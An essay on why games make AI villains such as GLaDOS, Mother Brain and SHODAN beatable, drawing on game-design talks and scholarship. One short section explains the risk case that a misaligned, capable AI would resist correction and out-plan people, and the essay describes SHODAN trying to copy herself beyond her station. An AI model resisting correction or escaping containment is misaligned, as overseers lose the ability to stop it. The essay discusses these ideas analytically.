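# The Beatable Boss: Why Games Need AI Antagonists That Can Be Defeated, and What Players May Learn from Them

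## Game AI, AI villains and misaligned AI

A hostile computer is a stock villain in video games, and in most games that have one, the player beats it. *Portal*, a puzzle game that the American company Valve released in 2007, is a well-known example. The player is a test subject in a laboratory run by GLaDOS, a computer that speaks in a woman's voice and tries to kill her. In the last room, GLaDOS is a huge machine hanging in the centre, and a launcher fires rockets at the player. The player's only tool opens pairs of linked portals, so that a rocket flying into one comes out of the other. She uses them to redirect the rockets at GLaDOS. Each hit knocks a part loose, and she drops the parts into an incinerator before poison gas fills the room.

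Valve made this fight easy on purpose. In *Integrating Narrative and Design* (2008), a talk to other game developers, project lead Kim Swift and lead writer Erik Wolpaw said harder versions had left test players bored, lost or frustrated. Swift said that nothing frustrates a player more than reaching the finale and failing to beat the boss, and that Valve wanted everyone to hear the song at the end. The story also explains why GLaDOS can be beaten. When an audience member asked why she had an incinerator in her room, Swift said the fictional company behind GLaDOS had made sure her surroundings could destroy her if she ran amok, as Shacknews reported in *GDC 08* (2008).

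Game designers make sure that players can defeat an AI villain, but we can't assume that anyone has done the same for real AI. Some people who worry about AI think these villains teach players a bad lesson, because audiences who have watched the computer lose many times may come to expect that a dangerous real AI could be confronted and beaten too. Testing that claim requires care with the term "AI", which means different things to scriptwriters, game programmers and researchers who study the risks.

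### Three things that share a name

An AI character is a machine mind in the story of a game or a film, such as GLaDOS or HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The character's intelligence is part of the plot, and no real computer needs to have it. GLaDOS's scheming consists of recorded lines that Wolpaw wrote. Valve ran each line through a text-to-speech program, the actress Ellen McLain imitated the result, and Valve processed her recording to make it sound more mechanical. Wolpaw explains this procedure in the game's commentary track, which Combine OverWiki's *Developer commentary/Portal* transcribes. At first McLain only had to copy the program's flat sound, but later the team wanted feeling and gave her directions such as "explosively indignant". Wolpaw wrote six minutes of dialogue for the last fight because the poison gas gave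 the player about that long.

Game AI is the software that controls opponents and other characters in a game, whatever they represent. These characters include "dragons, robots, or even rodents", according to O'Reilly's *Introduction to Game AI*. The methods can be very simple. A creature can chase the player by moving along the horizontal and vertical axes until its coordinates match the player's. A finite-state machine, one of the most common techniques, is a list of behaviours with if-then rules for switching between them. For example, a rule might make a creature attack if the player is at a distance of 10 and the creature's health is 100.

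Game AI differs from academic AI more in its purpose than in its methods. In *What is Game AI?*, Kevin Dill (2013) describes academic AI, the kind universities teach, as building agents that act to maximise their chances of success, whereas game AI aims to appear intelligent and give the player a particular experience. *A Python Engine for Teaching Artificial Intelligence in Games* (2015) describes a more modest goal, an illusion that only has to last a short time, and notes that a good finite-state machine can achieve it.

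Dill's best example is the original *Warcraft*, a strategy game from 1994. The software waited a fixed time, then produced enemy soldiers just beyond the player's sight until the player's defences had nearly collapsed. Then it stopped, and the player defeated the remaining soldiers and won. Dill checked this account with Bob Fitch, who led AI work on the developer's strategy games. Software that maximised its chances of success would have sent another wave. Dill adds that the trick works only on players who do not know about it, because players dislike being patronised.

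Soren Johnson (2008), who worked on the *Civilization* series of strategy games, announced a talk on the difference between "good" AI and "fun" AI with the question "Do we even want the AI to win?" He also hoped to show that *Civilization* could never have a fair difficulty level, one at which the software plays the same game as the human. A player who beats the computer has therefore not won a contest of strategy on equal terms.

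Game AI can control characters that are not AIs in the story, such as dragons. In *Skyrim*, Bethesda's 2011 fantasy game, software decides when dragons attack and how strong they are. Early in the game, it picks a weaker dragon and a moment when the player has companions or can use the surroundings, as the designer Bruce Nesmith explained in VideoGamer's *In Skyrim dragons won't attack you until you're ready*. In *Dragon Age: Inquisition*, another fantasy game, the player fights "towering dragons" alongside three software-controlled allies, according to the opening of *Dragon Age Inquisition's Utility Scoring Architecture* in Game AI Pro 3. Its developers used a modular approach for both those allies and the game's creatures, according to the summary of Sebastian Hanlon's 2016 talk, *Getting Inquisitive About the AI of 'Dragon Age Inquisition'*. GLaDOS, by contrast, is a computer in her story,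 but her personality comes from a script.

Real AI systems include chatbots, programs that write and run code, and any more capable systems that follow them. A misaligned AI is a real AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. It need not be malicious or conscious. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy.

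Researchers worry about AI systems that are both misaligned and superintelligent. Developers train modern systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so they cannot simply look up which goals a system has acquired. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. If that system were also a superintelligence, it might out-plan everyone who tried to stop it. The result would be loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct, stop or contain the system.

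This worry concerns an agent close to Dill's academic AI, which acts to succeed. The *Warcraft* software is nearly the opposite, since its designers made it hold back when it could have won.

Until recently, games could leave out real AI systems, but developers have begun to put language models, the technology behind chatbots, inside them. *What Can I Do for You* (2026) describes a companion character in a virtual-reality puzzle game. The program sends the player's speech and the state of the game to a language model as text, then converts the model's answer into speech and actions in the game. The researchers compared four ways of dividing the work between player and companion. Help from the companion reduced the player's workload. But when it acted on its own, without interaction, players felt less involved and enjoyed the game less, so even a friendly AI has to leave them something to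 do.

In the dialogue game *RogueAI* (2026), the player questions two AI characters, one truthful and one deceitful, to work out which of them committed a malicious act. A language model can invent the whole scenario. It writes a page of facts for the player and a hidden brief for each character, and is instructed to make the deception "subtle and detectable only in retrospect". A separate prompt produces hints for the player, each a single question of at most 80 characters. Here a real AI system serves as game AI, plays an AI character and produces lies, but it is not misaligned in the sense above, because its makers asked for the lies. A player who catches the liar has beaten an assigned role, with hints available, rather than a system that deceives for its own ends.

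### Bosses, victory conditions and retries

A victory condition is the state of play that counts as winning under a game's rules. Many early video games had none, and players chased points until they lost. GamesRadar's *The reason why boss battles will never die* dates the change to *dnd*, a game that Gary Whisenhunt and Ray Wood wrote in the mid-1970s for PLATO, a computer system at the University of Illinois. They wanted players to be able to finish their quest, so they added an ultimate treasure, the Orb. To make the Orb worth having, they had a golden dragon guard it.

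The dragon was a boss, a single strong opponent that closes a stage or a whole game and tests what the player has learned. A good game teaches those skills before the fight. Seth Killian, a designer whom GamesRadar interviewed, complains of games that spend hours teaching one set of skills and then demand a different set in the last fight. Valve nearly made that mistake with GLaDOS. Swift and Wolpaw recalled that early test players ignored the incinerator in her room and thrashed about because nothing had taught them to use it. The team added a scene, well before the end, in which the player has to burn a box that she has carried through an entire level. Players learned the skill without pressure, and they already had a grudge against GLaDOS when they met her.

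Most players still lose to a boss now and then, and what happens after a loss matters as much as the fight. A retry lets players attempt the fight again using what they learned. Dill imagines the beaten player thinking "You tricked me this time" and reloading from a saved game, more eager than before. Killian thinks the best outcome is that a player loses and can name the clever move that would have won.

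Retries favour the player, who learns from each attempt while the opponent usually retains nothing. Most game AI follows fixed rules, which developers prefer because they are fast and easy to test. O'Reilly concedes that such behaviour becomes predictable after a little play. A game is winnable if a player with enough skill and enough retries can reach the victory condition, and developers have a commercial reason to keep it that way. Wetzel and Anderson, in *What You See Is Not What You Get*, observe that a programmer may reasonably want to build the "winningest" opponent, while the person paying for the game just wants to have fun.

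### AI villains in games since the 1980s

Computers have served as the villain for more than forty years. The table gives some of the better-known cases.

| Year | Game | Developer | AI character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | *Tron* | Bally Midway | Master Control Program |
| 1986 | *Metroid* | Nintendo | Mother Brain |
| 1994 | *System Shock* | Looking Glass Studios | SHODAN |
| 1995 | *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* | Cyberdreams and The Dreamers Guild | AM |
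| 1999 | *System Shock 2* | Irrational Games and Looking Glass Studios | SHODAN |
| 2007 | *Portal* | Valve | GLaDOS |
| 2011 | *Portal 2* | Valve | GLaDOS and Wheatley |
| 2017 | *Horizon Zero Dawn* | Guerrilla Games | HADES |
| 2021 | *Inscryption* | Daniel Mullins Games | P03 |
| 2023 | *System Shock* (remake) | Nightdive Studios | SHODAN |

Games with older AI villains are still on sale. A remastered *System Shock 2* came out in 2025 and reached Nintendo's Switch 2 in June 2026, so someone who uses a chatbot every day can encounter its 1999 villain for the first time.

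### Two separate questions

The claim that these villains mislead people is really two claims, and either could be true without the other.

One claim is that people who defeat SHODAN or GLaDOS come away more inclined to believe that a real misaligned AI could be defeated. Testing it would require psychological evidence about what people believe and whether playing such games or watching such films changes it. A player may understand that GLaDOS loses because Valve wanted everyone to see the ending, and draw no conclusion about computers. Or the player may take something else from the game, such as a general distrust of machines that talk.

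The other claim, about machines, is that the belief is false and that people who tried to confront a real misaligned AI would lose or would never get the chance. A survey of players can't settle this, because the answer depends on what AI systems can do, how closely people watch them, and how early someone notices that a system has gone wrong. The answer may also vary by system, since people might well shut down a weak misaligned system and fail against a superintelligence.

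Anyone who says that beatable villains mislead the public has to claim both that players learn from games that AI can be beaten and that real AI cannot be. The same two claims are needed to apply to these villains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls good-story bias, the habit of overrating the probability of futures that make good stories. If players learn from games that AI can be beaten, and it can, the games have done no harm in this way. If it cannot, but players never took that lesson from games, any false confidence the public has must come from somewhere else.

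## Why a game usually has to be winnable

Designers make AI villains beatable because of what people want from a game, which has little to do with AI. They make dragons, racing drivers and rival empires beatable for the same reasons.

A game is winnable if a player can eventually win through skill and retries, even if the game is difficult, unfair and ends unhappily.

### Hard, unfair and tragic games

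In *Difficulty is the point*, Chatfield describes many video games as journeys that most players will not complete. Such a game is still winnable if the people who gave up could have finished it with more practice.

"Fair" can mean that both sides play by the same rules. A beginner's chess game against a grandmaster is fair in this sense, but the beginner has no real chance. The original *Warcraft* was unfair because only the player had to pay for soldiers, but the player still won.

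"Fair" can also mean that a game rewards good play. In a column for other developers, Designer Notes' *GD Column 7* (2009), the *Civilization* designer Soren Johnson says a game treats players fairly if it rewards successful play and doesn't punish them arbitrarily just to keep up the challenge. The game scholar Jesper Juul thinks this kind of fairness separates games from ordinary life. In a book extract, Salon's *Video games make us all losers!* (2013), he writes that good games give people a fair chance to make up for their failures, which the regular world doesn't guarantee.

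A game can be winnable without a happy ending. Juul separates real failure, when a player spends time on a goal and doesn't reach it, from fictional failure, which befalls a character in the story. In the western *Red Dead Redemption*, the player can complete the game only by sacrificing the hero to save his family. A few years earlier, in the early 2000s, Juul had thought that nobody could make such a game, and the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan had asked who would want to spend hours playing *Anna Karenina* in order to throw the heroine under a train. A designer could therefore let the player win a game in which the AI villain triumphs.

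### The design argument

The usual argument for winnability has four steps:

1. Players act for a goal that the game gives them.
2. They keep making an effort only if they see some prospect of success.
3. The designer decides how strong the opponent is.
4. So a designer who wants people to keep playing should give them an opponent they can beat.

Many players pursue a game's goal without caring much whether they win. In *Games and the art of agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen builds on the work of Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A marathon runner could take a taxi to the finish line but doesn't, because the running is the point. Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which people play for the sake of winning, from striving play, in which they adopt the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. He plays racquetball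 with his wife for health and enjoyment, and argues that he could sensibly refuse free professional lessons offered only to him, because they would make the couple's games one-sided.

A striving player needs a goal that looks reachable, because it is hard to try wholeheartedly for something you know to be impossible. The trying matters because, according to Nguyen, the struggle absorbs only people who are really trying to win. A friend told him about a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at *Monopoly* so much that he kept giving his father cash to keep him in the game. Nguyen finds the story funny because the boy has missed something essential about playing. Even in *Twister*, where the best part is the collapse, a fall is funny only if the players were trying to stay up.

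There is some evidence that the prospect of success matters. In *Fear of Failing?*, Juul (2009) reports a test with 85 people he recruited online. They played a cross between *Pac-Man* and *Snake*, steering a snake that ate pills and avoided enemies, with three lives to get through four levels. Players who lost some lives and then finished rated the game highest, above those who finished without losing any. The pattern is only suggestive, since differences that large would appear about 6% of the time by chance alone.

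In a stronger result, Juul also found that players who blamed their failure on their own mistake liked the game more than players who said it was too hard. That fits the argument, because a player can correct a mistake. But people who enjoy a game may also be more willing to take the blame. The sample was narrow too, since 73 of the 85 participants were men and most played games often.

The way a game reports failure can also affect whether players expect to improve. *In Search of Lost Time* (Juul, 2010) draws on the theory of learned helplessness, which holds that people may give up if they blame themselves for failing and think they can't get better. When players lose at the phone game *Super Real Tennis*, a message advises them to "check basic operation methods", however long they have been playing. *Brain Age* commonly gives players a "brain age" older than their real one, but offers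 exercises to bring the number down. Juul expects players to find *Brain Age*'s bad result more motivating, because practice can change it.

Game designers can offer players a prospect of success because they shape both the player's abilities and the world the player faces, as Nguyen points out in *Précis of Games*, and so can make the two fit. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an example from an Oxford University Press blog post, the player can run and jump, and the world is full of dangers to run past and jump over. Nguyen contrasts such obstacles, which people design for the human mind to solve, with tasks like curing cancer or predicting elections, which nobody adjusted to suit the people who have to do them.

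Enemies are obstacles too. In *Good AI is Predictable*, Steckly (2016) sees only one meaningful difference, for a designer, between an enemy and a spike pit, which is that the enemy follows more complicated rules. A goomba, one of the small walking enemies in the *Mario* games, has no goals and no way to win. The same is true of GLaDOS. If her poison gas kills the player, she gains nothing, and the player tries again.

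The conclusion goes slightly further than the premises, which require a reachable goal rather than a beatable opponent. In *Alien: Isolation*, for example, the player can't kill the alien but can survive it and finish the game. Still, if the goal of a game is to defeat the villain, the villain has to be beatable.

### "Good" AI and "fun" AI

Johnson distinguishes "good" game AI, which acts as the player's opponent and tries to win, from "fun" game AI, which serves as an extension of the game's design and is meant to lose in a way that satisfies the player.

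In a 2009 exchange among developers that Johnson published as *AI and Designers Discussion*, Alex Hutchinson, then a creative director at EA Montreal, described a disagreement with his programmers. They wanted enemy soldiers to be smart, staying in cover and sprinting to new cover whenever the player got around them. Hutchinson wanted an outflanked soldier to look shocked and then give the player an easy shot. He wrote that he stopped having fun if the soldier fled and he missed. Josh Mosqueira of Ubisoft Montreal, a former infantry sergeant, was having the same arguments with his own team. He knew that real soldiers move from cover to cover, but he wanted players to predict the enemy's moves and feel clever for outwitting it.

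*Civilization* is a harder case, which Johnson places between the two extremes in his Designer Notes talk *Playing to Lose*. The player leads one civilization, software leads the others, and all of them appear to play the same game of settling land, trading, researching technologies and going to war. Players therefore expect capable rivals, but Johnson found that they resented rivals that acted like capable humans.

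In the first *Civilization*, the computer's civilizations automatically declared war on a human player who was leading by 1900 AD. Players complained that the computer was ganging up on them, though Johnson thinks most of them would have done the same to a human leader. By *Civilization III*, his team had made sure that the software ignored whether a rival was human when conducting diplomacy, but the complaints continued. The computer's civilizations sold technologies to poor neighbours for whatever gold they could get, as enterprising human players did. This kept the computer's civilizations at about the same level, and players suspected a cartel. For *Civilization IV*, the developers deliberately crippled trade between the computer's civilizations.

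At higher difficulty levels, the computer got discounts on units, buildings and technologies. Few players minded, because the effect on any one turn was small. But they were angry when a computer civilization instantly received a free Wonder, a great building that normally takes many turns to complete, and this felt different from losing the race for a Wonder to a rival with steady discounts.

In a later interview, Designer Notes' *Donkeyspace AI Interview*, Johnson says the double standard exists because nobody puts themselves in an AI's shoes. Players understand why a human would betray an ally, but they call an AI that does the same "crazy". Johnson says designers generally want the AI "to grasp defeat from the jaws of victory." His own AI doesn't rush the player with an early attack, partly because early attacks are hard to program and partly because players would have a bad time.

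His own strategy game *Old World* includes a mode called Competitive AI for people who want the opposite. In it, rival nations dislike the player for winning, attack a player who expands too fast and unite near the end against whoever is ahead. Players face these ruthless opponents only if they turn the mode on.

A weaker opponent isn't necessarily a better one. In *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola*, Johnson (2010) discusses the critic Tom Chick's complaint that he often enjoys learning a strategy game, then loses all interest when he discovers that its AI is bad. In *Empire: Total War*, the computer couldn't coordinate its ships and soldiers well enough to invade by sea. A player who noticed could leave the coast undefended, which removed much of the strategy. The designer of *Rise of Nations* avoided this problem by changing the rules so that soldiers who reach the shore turn into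 boats. Johnson wants designers to make such sacrifices for the AI because a player who has mastered a game needs something to use that mastery on. Juul had a similar experience with the puzzle game *Meteos*. He finished its main mode on his first attempt, which made him so angry that he didn't play it again for more than a year.

### Programs built to win

Some game-playing programs are purely "good" AI, in that their makers wanted them to win and weren't concerned with whether opponents enjoyed the game. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. In 2019 AlphaStar, from the AI company DeepMind, reached a rank above 99.8% of human players in the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

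Studios rarely put such an opponent into a game at full strength. For a long time, most of them couldn't have built one for a complicated strategy game. Tara Teich, an AI programmer who joined the 2009 exchange, said she made the computer as strong as she could, since it still wouldn't be as good as a human. She then weakened it for easier levels and gave it extra advantages on harder ones. Players could win those games partly because the software was not very good.

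AlphaStar removed that obstacle for one game, but others remain. Johnson notes in the interview that machine learning suits chess and Go because their rules never change and success means only winning. A studio keeps changing a game's rules during development, and it cares about the player's experience. Dill adds that designers need to adjust an opponent's behaviour directly. They can't easily hand that job to a learning program, because nobody knows how to write a formula for "fun" or "excitement".

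Strong opponents also drive beginners away, even if they are far weaker than AlphaStar. In Tuts+'s *Making AI Fun*, a developer recalls a simple game AI that chased high-scoring moves and ignored defence. It played badly but still crushed new players, who lost interest. After several revisions didn't help enough, the team made the computer choose its moves at random. Far more players stayed, though some still lost. The team kept the serious version for higher levels.

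Players can react much more strongly when they think an unbeatable opponent was secretly a machine. In 2023 players sued the mobile-game company AviaGames for fraud, accusing it of using "unbeatable" bots against them, according to JIPEL's *Angry Gamers*. They had believed they were playing other people, so their complaint was about more than the game's difficulty.

A designer can also build an opponent that tries to win but still leaves an opening. PROCJAM's *Writing Interesting AI* describes one for a turn-based game. The computer makes a winning move if it has one. Otherwise it blocks the player's winning move, and if there is nothing to block, it moves at random. It beats careless players, but a good player can beat it by setting up two winning moves at once, because it can block only one.

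### The arithmetic of retries

Even a strong opponent becomes beatable if the player can keep trying. Suppose a player has a chance p of winning each attempt at a boss fight, and so a chance 1 − p of losing it. If the attempts don't affect one another, the chance of losing all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of winning at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the player's chance of winning each attempt, is 5%, the chance of at least one win in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The player is more likely than not to have won after 14 attempts. Without a retry, as in a real catastrophe, the chance would stay at 5%.

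Real players also learn, so p rises. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if p starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after every loss. This rate is invented but modest.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one win, p fixed at 5% | Chance of at least one win, p rising by one point per loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 20 | 64% | 96% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.9% |

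With this small amount of learning, 20 attempts do more for the player than 50 attempts without it.

Suppose a game consists of ten fights, each with a 50% chance of success. If a single loss ends the game, about one run in a thousand will reach the end. If players can repeat each fight as often as they like, nearly everyone who persists will finish. This difference helps explain how designers could make single fights very hard without making their games unwinnable. Early arcade games usually gave the player three lives. Juul traces how unlimited retries gradually replaced limited lives in single-player games through the 1990s and 2000s.

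Once retries are unlimited, a player who fails loses mainly time. In *Flywrench*, the player dies every few seconds but loses only a second or two of progress, so 50 failures waste very little time. If each failure set the player back half an hour, 50 of them would take 25 hours, and most people would quit long before they had tried enough times to make a win likely. The n in the formula is the number of attempts a player is willing to make.

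More attempts also can't help if p is zero. Juul got stuck in a desert level of *Patapon*, a game where the player commands a small army by pressing buttons in rhythm. He kept repeating a sequence that had worked before, and his warriors kept burning to death in the sun. He couldn't tell whether the problem was his timing or his whole approach. He finally learned from a web search that he needed a rain miracle, which he couldn't remember having heard of. The search also returned more than 150,000 results, and Juul was relieved to conclude that the game was at fault. He then put it away for months.

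Designers can influence what players learn from a retry. In many older home-computer games, the monsters appeared in the same places at the same times on every attempt, so players could win by memorising a sequence of moves. *Uncharted 2*, an action game from 2009, varies the enemies' movements each time the player retries a section, so players have to improve by getting better at fighting rather than by memorising.

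### Arcade games that always end in defeat

Two of the best-known arcade games seem to be counterexamples to the argument for winnability, since neither has a final victory and both were enormously popular. In *Space Invaders* (1978), the player shoots from below at rows of aliens marching down the screen. Each time the player destroys them all, another wave appears, until the player loses. In *Missile Command* (1980), the player defends six cities against missiles that come faster and faster. The game ends when the last city is gone, and the words "The End" fill the screen.

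Arcade owners benefited when players lost, because a machine earned more money when each game ended quickly and the next customer put in a coin. But that doesn't explain why people kept paying to play.

Nguyen gives the example of two tennis players trying to keep a rally going. They can't win, because someone will eventually miss, but they can succeed at making the rally long. *Space Invaders* offers many successes of this kind. Players can't stop the invasion, but they can shoot any single alien, clear a wave, or beat yesterday's score or a friend's. A player who reaches the fifth wave has done better than one who dies in the second.

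Card players have accepted similar terms for much longer. Juul notes that most games of solitaire end unsolved, and people deal the cards again. He calls the goal of such a game transient because it expires when the session ends. A permanent goal stays open until the player reaches it, and the achievement then lasts. Someone who has completed the story-based shooter *BioShock*, for example, will always have completed it.

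The premise that effort needs a prospect of success is right only if success includes more than winning the whole game. Players need progress they can achieve, and a final victory is one form of it. A designer who wants an unbeatable enemy can instead let players raise their score, clear more waves or survive longer.

An unwinnable game is harder to make work when it has a story. People will play *Space Invaders* again for a higher score, but they continue a story largely to find out how it ends. A game like *Portal* therefore has an ending for players to reach, and because GLaDOS stands in the way, she has to be beatable.

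## The boss and its weak point

A player who meets a boss for the first time usually doesn't know how to beat it. Designers have to let the player find out, preferably without stating the answer outright. They rely on the same few techniques whether the boss is a dragon, a zombie or a computer.

### How players learn to beat a boss

Most attacks start with a warning, which designers call a tell. The boss raises an arm or roars before it strikes, and a player who recognises the sign has time to dodge. Jaroslav Švelch's *Player vs. Monster* (2023), a history and critique of monsters in games, gives an example from the 2018 action game *God of War*. The animator Sophie Evans wanted a dragon to lift its claw as high as possible before slamming it down, but she realised that the claw would leave the camera's view, which would be unfair to the player.

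The attacks also repeat. One of the first bosses in *Bloodborne*, a 2015 horror game known for its hard fights, is the Cleric Beast, a gaunt giant with horns and claws. Its movements seem impossible to read at first, but Švelch sorts them into four basic attacks, all of which the player can avoid. The player can also see that one of its arms is much larger than the other. That arm delivers the most dangerous grabs, so it is safer to stand on the other side.

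When a boss repeats its attacks, the player can learn to counter them one at a time. Suppose it has four attacks, and the player has four possible responses to each, only one of which works. There are 4^4, or 256, possible sets of responses, so a player who had to guess a whole set at once could fail up to 255 times. But a player who sees which attack did the damage can work on each one separately, making at most three wrong guesses per attack, or 12 in all. If the boss changed the right responses after every attempt, the player couldn't use those mistakes to rule anything out.

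Many bosses also have phases. Just as the player begins to expect a win, the Cleric Beast shrouds itself in red vapour and starts using fiercer moves. The player then has more to learn, but the second set of moves is as fixed as the first.

The player also needs a chance to strike back, which a weak point provides by giving the boss a built-in vulnerability to discover and exploit. GamesRadar traces the flashing weak point from the early arcade shooters to modern 3D games. In *Shadow of the Colossus*, which has no ordinary enemies, the player climbs 16 giants and stabs them in spots called "vitals", as Švelch describes in *The Strange Melancholy of Slaying Monsters*. The weak point can also be a matter of timing. The designer Seth Killian describes a standard pattern in the *Dark Souls* games, in which a boss makes a brutal attack and is then briefly open to a counterattack.

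*Dark Souls* also shows how much knowledge and position can matter. Its first boss appears when most players are too poorly equipped to do anything but run away. About 15 minutes later, they reach a ledge above the same monster, and a falling strike removes much of its health.

Some designers have broken these rules. Bosses in the *King of Fighters* series could react instantly to the player's button presses. According to GamesRadar, fighting-game designers cheated because game AI at the time wasn't good enough to challenge a skilled player fairly. In other games, designers usually limit how fast the computer reacts. Kazunori Inoue, who programmed enemies for the action game *Bayonetta*, says he never gives a monster a dodge that he couldn't perform himself in the same time.

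Inoue's monsters adapted to players only during development. He quietly watched colleagues play, and if they relied too much on one move, he gave the monster a counter to it. Švelch notes that AI that learns from the player was far from common in commercial games.

### Contained and sublime monsters

Švelch argues that monsters lose much of their mystery when designers turn them into solvable problems. He distinguishes sublime monsters, which stay beyond human understanding, from contained monsters, which people have reduced to known rules. The term "sublime" comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who used it for experiences that overwhelm the imagination. In an ancient Mesopotamian poem, for example, the god Marduk's limbs are "impossible to understand, too difficult to perceive". The horror writer H. P. Lovecraft got a similar effect by refusing to say exactly what his monsters looked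 like.

People were containing monsters long before they had computers. Medieval scholars listed dragons in bestiaries, along with the countries where they supposedly lived. In Greenland, Inuit shamans made a monster called a tupilaq from parts of dead animals to kill an enemy. Descriptions of it varied from person to person. When European colonists wanted to see one, Inuit carvers turned the monster into whale bone statuettes that visitors could buy.

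A game developer has even less room for vagueness. Before a player can fight a dragon, the developer has to decide how far its fire reaches, how many blows will kill it and what it does when the player steps back. Švelch cites the game scholar Espen Aarseth's comparison of Smaug, the dragon in Tolkien's *The Hobbit*, with a dragon in the online game *EverQuest*. Readers can't do anything to Smaug, but players can test the *EverQuest* dragon, work out how it responds and plan around it.

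*God of War* takes its players through this change. Its bestiary is written in the voice of the hero's young son. His entry on a giant called the Stone Ancient begins with amazement that such creatures are still alive. After more encounters, he adds advice on killing them.

Švelch also connects the video-game enemy with military thinking. By the 1820s, Prussian officers were playing wargames in which dice stood for chance and points measured how much damage a unit could take. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on a device to predict the movements of enemy bombers so that gunners could hit them. That work led to cybernetics, which shaped American military projects during the Cold War. The historian Peter Galison argues that Wiener came to see the whole world as a struggle with a ruthless but calculable opponent, a view Galison calls the "ontology of the enemy".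 The US military also paid for much of the technology behind video games, including graphic displays and computers that respond in real time.

This history may help explain why so many creatures in games only attack. We need it less to explain why players can calculate what those creatures will do, since a developer who had never heard of Wiener would still have to give a dragon numbers and rules.

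Arasu (2023), reviewing *Player vs. Monster*, objects that many bosses in *Bloodborne* and similar games remain sublime because of their music, their mysterious histories and, above all, their extreme difficulty. Švelch accepts that monsters can be sublime to different degrees, and describes finding a huge winged creature asleep in the moonlight in a cave in *Bloodborne*. He admired it for a few minutes and left, but it stayed mysterious because he chose not to fight it. Arasu is probably right that a boss can still inspire awe after a player has learned its moves, but by then the player knows that the boss can be beaten.

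In his summary of the book, Švelch says that killing monsters so easily suggests "all our fears and problems can be destroyed with strength or firepower". This is his interpretation of the games, and he doesn't set out in the book to measure what players believe. The book is also mainly about fantastic creatures, and Švelch says only that some of his findings may apply to robots. Whether they apply to AI characters depends on how fights with those characters work.

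### Mother Brain

The villain of Nintendo's 1986 game *Metroid* is Mother Brain, which the game's manual calls a "giant mechanical organism". It lies at the centre of Zebes, a fortress planet belonging to space pirates. The pirates have stolen a dangerous life-form called the Metroid, and Mother Brain plans to breed it and conquer space. The Galactic Federation's police have attacked Zebes and failed to take it, so as a last resort they send in one bounty hunter, Samus Aran.

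Samus starts with only a short-range beam, but her enemies' fortress contains almost everything she needs. She collects missiles and stronger weapons there, kills two lesser bosses and then enters the central base. The Metroids inside it cling to her and drain her energy. To kill one, she has to freeze it with an ice beam and hit it with five missiles.

Samus then has to break through the Zeebetite, the energy source that keeps Mother Brain alive. It doesn't attack, and only missiles can damage it. If she stops firing too soon, it recovers. Mother Brain sits in a tank and can't move, but guns and flying fireballs protect it. The manual tells players to find its weak point before they attack it with missiles. According to Omega Metroid's *Metroid Walkthrough*, killing it takes close to 30 shots. A countdown then begins, and she has to escape before the planet explodes.

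Players can win because Mother Brain stays in one place and depends on an energy source that Samus can reach. The defences are also predictable. The manual advises players to memorise where each enemy is likely to appear and how best to beat it, and it often gives the number of shots required, such as one for a yellow Zeb and two for a red one. If Mother Brain had moved the missiles or rearranged the guards after Samus's first visit, players couldn't have used what they had learned.

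### SHODAN

SHODAN, the villain of *System Shock* (1994), has more ambitious plans. She is the AI that runs Citadel Station, a space station near Saturn. The player is a hacker who removed her ethical restraints in exchange for an implant. The hacker wakes months later to find that she has killed most of the crew or turned them into mutants and cyborgs. She intends to fire the station's mining laser at Earth. When the hacker prevents that, she tries to release a virus, and then to copy herself into Earth's computer networks.

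If SHODAN copied herself beyond the station, the hacker would no longer have a single place to attack. The hacker stops her by destroying the station's antennas, then confronts her in cyberspace, which the game shows as a three-dimensional space inside the computer. There SHODAN has a visible form that the player can shoot. The player wins because SHODAN is still confined to the station and because the designers gave her something like a body, even though she is a program spread through the station's systems.

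The story also explains some of the player's retries. Citadel has machines that turn dead people into cyborgs. If the player finds one and flips its switch, it revives the hacker instead, and SHODAN never switches it back.

For most of the game, players know SHODAN through her messages, her cameras and the damage she has done. Warren Spector, who worked on the game, recalled that his team left the station empty because they couldn't simulate convincing conversations, so "we killed everyone off" (Švelch, 2019, *Always Already Monsters*). Players learn about the crew from the emails and logs they left behind.

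Keeping the villain out of reach also helps her stay threatening. GamesBeat's *Proper Villainy* praises *Portal* and *System Shock 2* for antagonists who are always present but whom the player can't reach until the climax. A player who keeps trying will win, so a villain who fought early would have to either die or escape so often that she became a joke.

### GLaDOS

GLaDOS watches the player through cameras, controls the tests and has gun turrets throughout the laboratory. In the final room, the player beats her with her own rockets and the incinerator.

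This fight replaced more complicated versions. Shacknews reports that Valve first tried one in which lasers chased the player, and then one, nicknamed "Portal Kombat" by the team, in which players had to redirect rockets while turrets shot at them. Players were so busy that they stopped listening to GLaDOS. In a third version, players had to chase her through the building, and they wandered around confused.

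The solution came from an earlier scene in which the player must escape a fire pit. Test players found it climactic, although Wolpaw said it was about the easiest puzzle at that stage of the game. Swift said this was because time pressure makes a task seem much more complicated than it is. The team therefore used a simple puzzle and a countdown for the ending.

By then, players had also practised redirecting rockets. In an earlier area, they use one to break a glass tube, which a Valve developer says in the commentary on Combine OverWiki was meant to "cement the training". The fight repeats the trick several times, and one student, James, in *Ending of Portal*, found it boring after the first hit. GLaDOS can run a laboratory, but she keeps letting her launcher fire rockets after seeing the player redirect them.

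### Vast in the story, local in the fight

Mother Brain threatens a galaxy, SHODAN threatens Earth and GLaDOS controls everything around the player, yet the player can destroy each of them in a single place. Each fight also gives the player chances to learn, and the boss doesn't adapt to what the player has learned.

SHODAN fits the last part least well, because she changes her plans when the hacker ruins them. But Looking Glass, the developer, wrote those changes in advance, and every player sees the same ones. Three famous examples also aren't enough to show how common the pattern is, especially since all three are from games that end with a fight.

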